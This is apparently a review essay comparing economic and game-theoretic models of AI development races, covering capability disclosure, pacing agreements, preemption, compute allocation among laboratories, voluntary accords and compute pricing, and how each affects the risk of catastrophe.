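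In the one-shot limit, openness about capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose one state has a capability of 1.2. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.63 and beats any weaker rival with a 37 percent risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, it can choose complete safety, which removes the risk. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.1, it lowers its safety level to 0.11, and the risk rises to 89 percent.

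Luck makes the second discovery much less dangerous. Consider two states that know they are equally capable. The calculation works as it did for teams that know no capabilities, except that lowering safety by a small amount ε now raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = 2/(me).

With enmity at 0.9, safety is 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. Both states take full precautions when m is about 2.2 or lower. In the original race, the same two states would take no precautions.

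Secrecy becomes safer more slowly as luck increases. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability may hope the rival is weak too, so it keeps taking risks, and luck lets it win more often. If it knew it was far behind, it would have less reason to try.

Emery and colleagues connect the decisiveness of the race, m, to how AI progresses. If developers can reach transformative AI by adding computing power to known methods, a small lead may settle the race, and hiding capabilities would be safer. If they still have to search for the right approach, luck matters more and openness is safer. The advice on disclosure reverses at some value of m, but nobody has measured m for AI, and states may disagree about it. They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can lead states to take more risk, because they behave as if the race were decisive.

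### Misjudging the rival

The states in this model may be uninformed, but they are never wrong on average, as real governments can be. Suppose the leader in the one-shot example, which chose a safety level of 0.6 because its lead was 0.3, wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1. It then chooses 0.2, which doubles the risk from 40 to 80 percent for no benefit, since it would have won anyway.

The opposite mistake, overestimating its lead, can lose the leader the race but reduces the danger for everyone. If the lead is really 0.1 and the leader believes it is 0.3, it again chooses a safety level of 0.6. A runner-up that knows the true lead can then win with a safety level just under 0.5. The risk is about 50 percent, compared with 80 percent if the leader had judged its lead correctly.

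*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* uses the missile race of the 1950s as an example of a country overestimating its rival. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The paper argues that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race.

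The paper's examples of states that knew they were far behind are countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its example of rivals that knew they were close is the space race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched one four months later.

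These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it. The missile race was dangerous because arsenals grew, whereas the danger in the model comes from skipped precautions. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also received civilian nuclear technology and risked retaliation if they cheated, so knowing they were behind was only one of their reasons for restraint.

### When the loser's system is dangerous too

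Emery and colleagues consider it unrealistic to count only the winner's precautions, because a system built by a losing developer could also do serious harm. They let the winner's safety count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. A state then bears the full cost of its own precautions in the race but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer of them. If neither state knows any capabilities, each multiplies its uncapped safety level by

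γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

When enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, this factor is 0.55. In the example with m at 5, the risk rises from 1 to 46 percent. Ignorance and luck had kept the risk at 1 percent only under the assumption that the loser's system could do no harm.

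## Rushing or waiting when rivals respond over time

Two recent models let developers decide at every moment whether to press ahead, but they differ on how greater danger affects that decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms give up perpetual racing if the danger is high enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when players deploy. Both models were solved mathematically rather than simulated, so they can be used to check simulations, which should give the same answers under the same assumptions.

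### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g below 1, so a firm at full speed outruns it. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits occurs at a rate λ, which may increase with the leader's distance above it. The follower's position doesn't affect the danger. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's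 at a smaller rate β, and the firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

The paper compares a racing profile, in which both firms go at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing profile. Under pacing, firms that are level and on the threshold both move at speed g, which keeps them on it. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to close the gap, and the leader does whatever is best for itself, which often means waiting.

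One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, r at 3 and g at 0.5. The calculations below use these values and the simplest kind of danger, a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. For each unit of current profit, the two patterns are then worth

pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.40

racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

Pacing is worth more than racing if λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5. Below that level, either firm would abandon a pacing arrangement, because whatever its rival does, it can get at least the value of racing.

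Now suppose a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm paces, it avoids all danger, but the rival's progress cancels the firm's profit growth. Pacing is worth 1/(r + β − gα), or 0.33, for as long as the lead lasts, and it beats racing if λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1. Above that level, the leader slows down even though its rival doesn't, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

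| Danger (λ) | Racing together | Pacing together | Leader pacing alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Pacing |

In these Markov perfect equilibria, each firm's choice depends only on the current positions and is its best choice from every position. In the middle row, where the chance of disaster is about 50 percent per unit of time, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

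Faster progress on safety helps because a pacing firm gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a danger of 0.7 is enough to rule out the racing profile.

The finding that high danger rules out perpetual racing applies only to firms that are still close to what safety research can handle. Existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up with them, so a pause far above the threshold gives up growth and still leaves the firms exposed. With λ at 1.5, firms that are level with each other pause only if they are within about 0.11 of the threshold. Further up, they race forever, even in the pacing profile. The limit is about 0.15 when λ is 10 but only 0.04 when λ is 100, because firms that expect disaster during a pause have little reason to pause.

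When two firms are level, one of them can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, as a leader can, because the other firm then sets the frontier. Racing is therefore a best reply to a rival that is certain to race, however high λ is. High danger stops the race only because it isn't credible that a rival is certain to keep racing, since a rival that found itself ahead near the threshold would also do better to slow down.

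### Hidden progress

A firm can respond to its rival only if it sees what the rival is doing. In one variant of the pacing model, a new system becomes public after a lag L, and it earns no profits and creates no danger until then. Each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races forever once it sees a breach. A firm that cheats can therefore race for a time L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never close.

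With a lag of 0.2, the cheat has a lead of 0.1 and, until the race ends, earns profits about 11 percent higher than in a level race. The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained.

| Danger (λ) | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The length of these lags in calendar time depends on how fast profits grow. If two racing firms' profits multiply by 2.7 in ten years, a lag of 0.2 is two years. If they multiply by 2.7 in one year, it is about ten weeks. Mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

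The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting an embedded evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work. The variant probably understates the need for this, because it assumes that internal systems are harmless. If they could cause a disaster before release, cheating would be less profitable, since a firm would face the danger before its cheating earned anything, but its rival would unknowingly face the same danger.

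Detection matters even more in a companion model by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). It assumes that stopping is permanent and that danger comes from building new capability, not from having it. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past a certain ceiling. At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too, so each can stop knowing that the other will follow. More danger lowers the ceiling. With one set of the paper's parameter values, the ceiling is 3.5 when the initial danger is 0.2 and 1.7 when it is 0.4, and the firms never start when it is 0.8.

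If each firm takes too long to detect that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. The same can happen if each suspects that its rival would never stop under any circumstances, and when trust is low enough, racing until disaster is the only possible outcome. But when trust is moderate, faster detection can make both firms stop later, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

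### A loss that cancels out

Tan models two states that can each deploy AGI at any time. The model uses real options theory, in which an investor can make an irreversible investment now or wait until it knows more. Uncertainty and the chance of a serious mistake normally favour waiting, but a state has reason to rush if its rival might take the prize first.

Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it is safe, which increases with the time spent on safety research. An unsafe system costs each state C, whichever of them deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first (the leader) and the other one (the follower) expect

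leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I

follower: −(1 − π)C.

Leading is better than following if

πV − (1 − π)C − I > −(1 − π)C.

The same expected loss appears on both sides, so it cancels, leaving πV > I. A state therefore prefers to lead when V exceeds I/π, however large C is.

For example, let V be 20, I be 10 and π be 80 percent. If C is 100, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. If C is 1,000, they expect −194 and −200. Leading is better by 6 in both cases. For a state that considers only its own gains and losses, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)C)/π, which is 37.5 when C is 100 and 262.5 when C is 1,000. Tan calls the range between I/π and this threshold the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect a loss. The region widens as the catastrophe gets larger.

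The loss no longer cancels out if a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. If it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent, its advantage from leading rises from 6 to 16 when C is 100, and to 106 when C is 1,000. The more such a state fears catastrophe, the more it hurries. Under the same formula, the state would rather let its rival lead if the two probabilities are swapped and C is 100, although Tan doesn't pursue this.

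Tan's two remedies make leading and following differ in other ways. The first is a liability that falls only on the leader. If it applies only when the system turns out to be unsafe, it must be 2C to make states wait as long as a planner who counted both states' losses. But Tan proposes that a state forfeit the money if it deploys without a safety certificate, whatever happens afterwards. Because this penalty is certain, it can be smaller, and in the example where C is 100 it would be 40 instead of 200. The second remedy is to share the prize, as under a windfall clause. If the follower gets 40 percent of it, states in the same example wait as long as the planner would.

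### What separates the two results

Tan compares leading with following, and in both cases a state deploys. The table below adds the case Tan leaves out, in which both states wait, and gives it a value of 0 in the example. If both states try to deploy, a coin toss decides which is first, and only that state bears the cost.

| One state's position | C = 20 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
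| It deploys, its rival waits | 2 | −14 | −194 |
| Both deploy | −1 | −17 | −197 |
| It waits, its rival deploys | −4 | −20 | −200 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying is better than waiting by 3 in every column if the rival deploys, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out in that case. If the rival waits, the better choice depends on that size. Deploying alone is better than mutual waiting when C is 20, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but much worse when C is 100 or 1,000. Once C exceeds 30, mutual waiting is stable and the states are in a coordination game. In this example, C exceeds 30 exactly when V lies inside the suicide region.

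Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, where a state that refrains from a first strike survives, so waiting is worth 0 and a more destructive war does deter an attack. Tan argues that AGI is different because the race has already started, and a state has to take its rival's acceleration as given. The cancellation depends entirely on this assumption about the rival's behaviour. If a state thinks there is some probability that its rival will deploy, regardless of what the state itself does, waiting is better when C is above the following levels.

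| Probability that the rival deploys | Waiting is better if C exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45 |
| 90% | 165 |
| 99% | 1,515 |
| 100% | No value is high enough |

Even a state that is 99 percent sure of its rival's intentions would wait if the catastrophe were bad enough, and extinction might well be that bad.

The older theory of preemption offers a better argument for Tan's result. Suppose AGI will one day be valuable and safe enough that a state would deploy it even if its rival were waiting. Both states know this, so each wants to move just before that date, then just before the other's new date, and so on. The planned date moves earlier until leading is no better than following, and that stopping point does not depend on C.

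This argument holds only if a state can win the whole contest by moving an instant earlier, with almost no loss of safety. Suppose instead that the shortest useful head start lowers the chance of a safe system from 80 to 79 percent. Jumping ahead of a rival that was about to deploy is then worthwhile only if C is below 280. In the pacing model, a firm that speeds up for a moment gains only a tiny lead, and its rival can respond, so restraint doesn't break down in this way.

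The other difference is whether a player's own restraint reduces the danger. If it does, even a loss that both sides share equally affects the decision. In Tan's model, restraint never reduces the danger once the rival moves, because the follower faces the same risk as the leader. In the pacing model, a leader that slows down lowers the danger for both firms until the follower catches up. A small change to the example also lets restraint reduce the danger. Suppose a state with no competitor close behind takes more care, so that its system is unsafe with probability 15 percent instead of 20. If C is 100, a state that waits while its rival deploys expects −15, compared with −17 if both deploy. Waiting is now the better choice whatever the rival does, as it is whenever C exceeds 60.

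The pacing model seems closer to the present industry, in which laboratories release one system after another and can respond to each other's releases. Tan's model would fit better if a single deployment could give its owner permanent control, but nobody knows whether one could. Statements by laboratory leaders suggest a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Neither gave anything up by saying so, and Amodei added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

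The disagreement affects predictions of what a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would achieve. Tan expects it to change little unless governments respond with liability or prize-sharing, because a higher estimate of C cancels out. But if the accident raised both states' estimates of C from 20 to 100, the table would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game, and an agreement to wait could hold. An accident might also convince states that safety is harder than they thought. If their estimate of π fell from 80 to 40 percent, the value above which they rush to deploy would double from 12.5 to 25, even in Tan's formula, so they would wait if AGI were worth 20.

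## Compute, research spending and the number of laboratories

In the pacing model, a firm chooses its speed directly, but a real laboratory needs computing power, or compute, to go faster, and it could also use that compute to serve customers or study safety. Gan's working paper models laboratories that divide their compute among these three uses, and gives dates and probabilities for the outcome. Gan reports that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and that he checked its output himself.

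### From compute to danger

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering (capability 0) to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field (capability 1). A laboratory's compute doubles every six months. The laboratory devotes a constant share x of this compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Research with a given amount of compute becomes ten times as fast between the two milestones. When x is 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and capability rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last three.

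Cutting research delays the end by less than one might expect, since compute keeps growing in the meantime. The length of the period in months is

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)).

Cutting the research share from 50 percent to 25 lengthens the period from 18 months to 22, and cutting it to 5 percent lengthens it to 33 months.

Using a capable system adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. A year of this research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

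Slowing down therefore lets the laboratory reach each level of capability with more knowledge, but keeps it there longer. Gan adds up the monthly hazard over the whole period. At full speed, this cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With half of all compute in research, an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure, for a net reduction of about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and no laboratory in the model would slow down, with or without rivals.

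### Why three laboratories race

Each laboratory chooses its research share once. It has a business worth 1, which it keeps no matter who wins, and it competes for a prize worth 3. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all of them.

Arriving a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because it discounts future profits at 3 percent a year, and by another 2.5 percent because it becomes more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. Its systems produce a third of the industry's hazard, so if it slows down alone, it gets a third of the safety it would get if all three laboratories slowed down. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the added safety from all three delaying would be worth at least 3 × 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, or about 8.3 percent.

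A common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. One of them wins the prize at any speed, so moving faster does not increase their joint gain from it, and the joint payoff includes the hazard to all of them. Under this rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay as long as it reduces the hazard by more than 0.25 percent.

| Case | Compute in research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
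|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing, head start half as valuable | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

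The first row repeats the model's inputs, and Gan fitted the contest to the 50 percent research share, so only the other rows are results. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers both figures "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

The results in those rows are sensitive to small changes. To accept a month's delay, a laboratory requires a saving of 5.0 percent when there are two laboratories, 8.3 percent when there are three and 10.6 percent when there are four. Those increases are enough to raise research from 11 percent of compute to 50 percent and then to the maximum of 95 percent, which leaves no compute for customers. Real laboratories need the revenue from customers, but Gan leaves it out of their payoffs, so nothing in the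 model keeps research below the maximum.

Adding laboratories also has a smaller effect if each one adds its own hazard. Gan's main version divides a fixed total hazard among the laboratories, so each takes into account a smaller part of it as others enter. His alternative version fixes the hazard per laboratory, and his formula then gives demands of 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for two, three, four and five laboratories. Each laboratory's research share can therefore fall as more enter, although total risk still rose in every case he calculated.

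### What the common rule assumes

A research share of 0.06 percent does not amount to a ban, because the laboratory's total compute grows rapidly. Over 69 months, compute grows nearly 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is by then about 1.7 times all the compute the laboratory had at the start. The result depends on compute doubling every six months for almost six years.

The common rule also depends on safety research on weak systems protecting against strong ones. Gan's formulas imply that laboratories under the rule spend 64 of the 69 months in the first half of the capability scale. They cross the second half, where most of the danger lies, in just under five months, compared with three at full speed. The rule works because safety knowledge in the model builds up with time, whatever systems researchers have to study. By month 69 this knowledge has cut the hazard about 380-fold, compared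 with roughly fivefold after 18 months at full speed. If only research done in the second half counted, the rule would add less than two months of useful research.

The AI Futures Project makes the same objection to any fixed limit on research compute, because most of the delay would come while AI capability is low, when extra time is least useful. It would prefer that outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and that the government cap that risk, perhaps at 1 percent a month. But it admits that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a government could use subjective ratings to punish a company it disliked.

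The laboratories' patience matters too. If they discounted profits at 9 percent a year instead of 3, the common rule would stop at a saving of 0.75 percent a month. This is the same stopping point as in the second row of the table, so the rule would produce 55 months and a 12 percent risk.

### How much the contest explains

Gan's central claim is that the contest for the prize drives the race. If the prize stops depending on speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But the contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent. The order matters because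 the two causes multiply each other: a laboratory that counts a third of its danger acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large.

The claim weakens when the technology is less dangerous. Gan repeated the analysis with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and refitted the model so that three laboratories still chose 50 percent research.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
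|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Saving from a month's delay when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Gap closed if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Average over both orders | 65% | 44% |

If the assumed risk is below about 11.8 percent, the calibration fails. The benefit of delay is then so small that laboratories would put more than half of their compute into research even if speed had no effect on the prize, so the contest isn't needed to explain their spending. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, below that limit. He argues that the probability in his model should be higher because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks that even a full-speed takeoff carries a 10 percent risk can't use this calibration to attribute the race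 to the prize.

The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and laboratories have more reason to hurry through the period. With a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals put 50 percent of their compute into research does best either by almost stopping research or by going as fast as it can. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's model run from 9 to 18 months. If a head start is worth as much as in the main case, laboratories put 95 percent of their compute into research when takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, and 33 percent when it lasts 36 months.

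The 50 percent research share also depends on assumptions about the value of safety research and the kind of danger. Gan sets the value of safety knowledge by supposing that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This figure also comes from the AI Futures Project's example, but the project attached it to risk caps, not to a pause. If the pause left the risk above about 49 percent, no contest would produce the 50 percent share. Nor would any contest do so if more than about 79 percent of the danger came from having systems in use, because slowing down prolongs that danger.

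More effective safety research lowers the risk in the model, but laboratories offset part of the reduction by speeding up. When safety research is 25 percent more effective, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent if speed is unchanged. The racing laboratories respond by raising the share of compute they spend on research from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent.

### One laboratory's restraint

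If one laboratory alone cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. Most of the fall comes from removing the restrained laboratory's third of the hazard, which alone would lower the risk to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown accounts for the other four points.

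The following payoffs, calculated from Gan's formulas, show why nobody volunteers.

| Situation | The laboratory in question | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It restrains itself, the others respond | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All three follow the common rule | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| It breaks the rule and puts 5% into research | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The common rule more than triples each laboratory's expected payoff. A laboratory that restrains itself alone is safer than before but has only about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize, and one that breaks the rule while the others follow it gains a great deal. The others cannot respond because laboratories in Gan's model choose one share for the whole period, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can speed up when they see a breach.

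Gan finds that after a small act of restraint by one laboratory, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the business each laboratory keeps, where N is the number of laboratories, and speed up if it is less. With three laboratories the threshold is 3. Gan sets the prize at exactly that multiple, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the other laboratories.

### Publishing everything

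Gan finds that laboratories keep to the slow pace of the common rule, even without a speed limit, if they all publish their capability findings immediately. They then work from one shared frontier, so no laboratory can get ahead and speed doesn't help it win the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances everyone's systems, so the laboratory takes into account all of the added hazard instead of only a third.

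Gan calls this an ideal form of open source, and real releases fall short of it. A laboratory that publishes its findings late has a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research to itself still has a reason to hurry. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read published findings. It also leaves out misuse by others who obtain the technology, since the only danger it includes is that the laboratories lose control. The result is best read as describing incentives among a fixed group of laboratories that cannot hide anything from each other.

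### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and contains nothing about how fast the companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race in his model, because only the research share determines speed and the accord leaves each laboratory free to choose that share. The accord could increase safety effort, however. If audits led every laboratory to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5, the risk would be about 46 percent if the research share stayed the same. But the laboratories would put all their remaining compute into research, and the risk would be 53.6 percent. Under a common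 rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

By contrast, an auditor with the power to delay a training run would limit the speed of research. The accord allows for later laws, but Gan points out that a law requiring the same four layers would still let each company set its own speed.

The AI Futures Project suggests rules that do limit it. In one version, companies must use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Putting those shares into Gan's formulas gives a takeoff period of 33 months and a risk of about 12 percent. The project expects the safety work to advance capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Including that effect shortens the period to 28 months and raises the risk to about 19 percent. In this model, a rule that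 laboratories might conceivably accept therefore gets most of the benefit of the 69-month rule, if the extra safety compute is as useful as Gan assumes.

### Who gives up the compute, and who catches up

More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources for a single regulated laboratory. Taking compute from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better systems and for the compute that research would release when the takeoff ends. In the main case, customers are the better source if they will get more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff. Below that share, research should contribute as well. Safety research should also come early, because the knowledge it produces reduces risk from then on. If customers give up services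 worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff, early safety research lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous version of the model.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a second companion paper, adds a rival country. In its model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. If both countries pause, compute keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed research would reach the frozen frontier sooner. After a 24-month pause, the follower could reach it in 5.7 months.

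In the paper's example, an agreement holds until month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below the 6.9 months it requires. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and a fixed 12-month window for the leader, but it makes sense that a pause becomes harder to police the longer it lasts, unless it also limits the growth of compute.

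Including a rival also changes which domestic rules look best. Gan finds that a cap on monthly risk, or a rule that companies may use only older models for research, lowers the leader's own risk but raises the global risk if the follower keeps racing. Such rules slow the leader late, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project counts the early delay from fixed shares as a drawback, but it is an advantage when a rival is racing.

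### A fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, every laboratory that enters the race brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, instead models an industry in which firms share a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more firms raises total spending on speed and lowers total spending on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. In both models, three laboratories are more dangerous than two, for related reasons, and neither result depends on the new laboratory being careless.

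In their model, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they still race, although they expect reaching AGI to make them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's result that a shared loss cancels out rests on the same reasoning, and both arguments are weaker when a firm's withdrawal would reduce the danger.

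Whether limits on compute help also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes AGI safer if there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if there are many. A government that restricts chips without considering the number of firms could therefore delay AGI but increase the risk from each system.

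The same paper finds better results from one firm's restraint than Gan's does. If a firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. In Gan's calibration, rivals also slow down when one laboratory makes a large cut, but that laboratory ends up worse off. The difference shows how much the value of a pledge depends on the form of the prize. In both models, the pledge must be believable, and it is hard to see what would make a laboratory's promise binding for years. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, since common limits relieve the pressure on all of them.

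### The price of compute

Governments can make compute dearer with taxes and export controls, or cheaper with subsidies. Jensen and colleagues ask what this does to safety when developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The chance of winning equals a developer's share of total performance. In the main version, each developer can independently cause a disaster that hits everyone. Performance p and the odds s that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

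p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α / p^θ.

The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher price makes the outcome safer if θ is larger than α/β and less safe if it is smaller.

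In an example with two developers, α and β are each 0.5, A is 10, B is 1, and a disaster causes each developer a loss equal to the value of the prize. Solving for the equilibrium gives these chances of disaster.

| θ | Compute costs 0.1 per unit | Compute costs 0.2 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 26% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 11% | 10% |

Values can be compared only within a row, because θ also changes the units in which the model measures safety. When θ is 0, more expensive compute mainly reduces safety research. When θ is 2, it keeps developers from building systems that they would struggle to control. When θ is 1, the two effects cancel exactly.

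Nobody has measured θ for the systems these models describe. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates, but this is little evidence about systems that might resist control. Gan's model assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount, so in the model scarcer compute would slow capability research without slowing safety research.

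Subsidizing compute for a single developer can reduce risk more than charging every developer the same price. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its competitors can't keep up, and it can spend freely on safety. In the model, the risk approaches zero as the price this developer pays approaches zero. A modest subsidy can raise the risk, because it increases performance without being large enough to end the competition. The result also assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A developer that valued extra performance for its own sake would not use all of its cheap compute for safety.

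Which developer it is better to subsidise depends on how the developers differ. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the other. When their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the one that thinks safety is harder often reduces safety. If they differ instead in how much they would suffer from a disaster, it is frequently better to subsidise the one that would suffer less. That developer cuts more corners when it is behind, so giving it a lead removes more danger, while its rival stays fairly careful even under pressure.

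To check these claims, Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer at many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held at every one. This is not a proof, so exceptions may exist between the combinations they tested.

### Competition without a race

Competition raises danger in all of these models because the winner gets something that the losers don't. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead describes a supply chain in which one provider sells access to an AI model to firms that build products on it. These firms bear costs when the AI model is unsafe, so they pay more for a safer one, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. More competition among these firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

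This doesn't contradict the race models, since the competitors here are the developer's customers and there is no finish line, but it does limit what anyone can conclude from "competition" in general. The argument also relies on harms that add to customers' costs, as a chatbot's errors do, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet adds nothing to those costs.

### Simulated companies with budgets

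Gan's laboratories and the developers in Jensen and colleagues' model divide their compute only once. In the agent-based model in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), simulated AI providers divide their money among research, safety and products in every round, so they can revise their budgets as results come in. A provider's gain in capability is proportional to the square root of its research budget, so quadrupling the budget doubles the gain. Gains also shrink as average capability approaches a ceiling of 1. Safety spending raises only the safety score, by an amount that varies at random between rounds.

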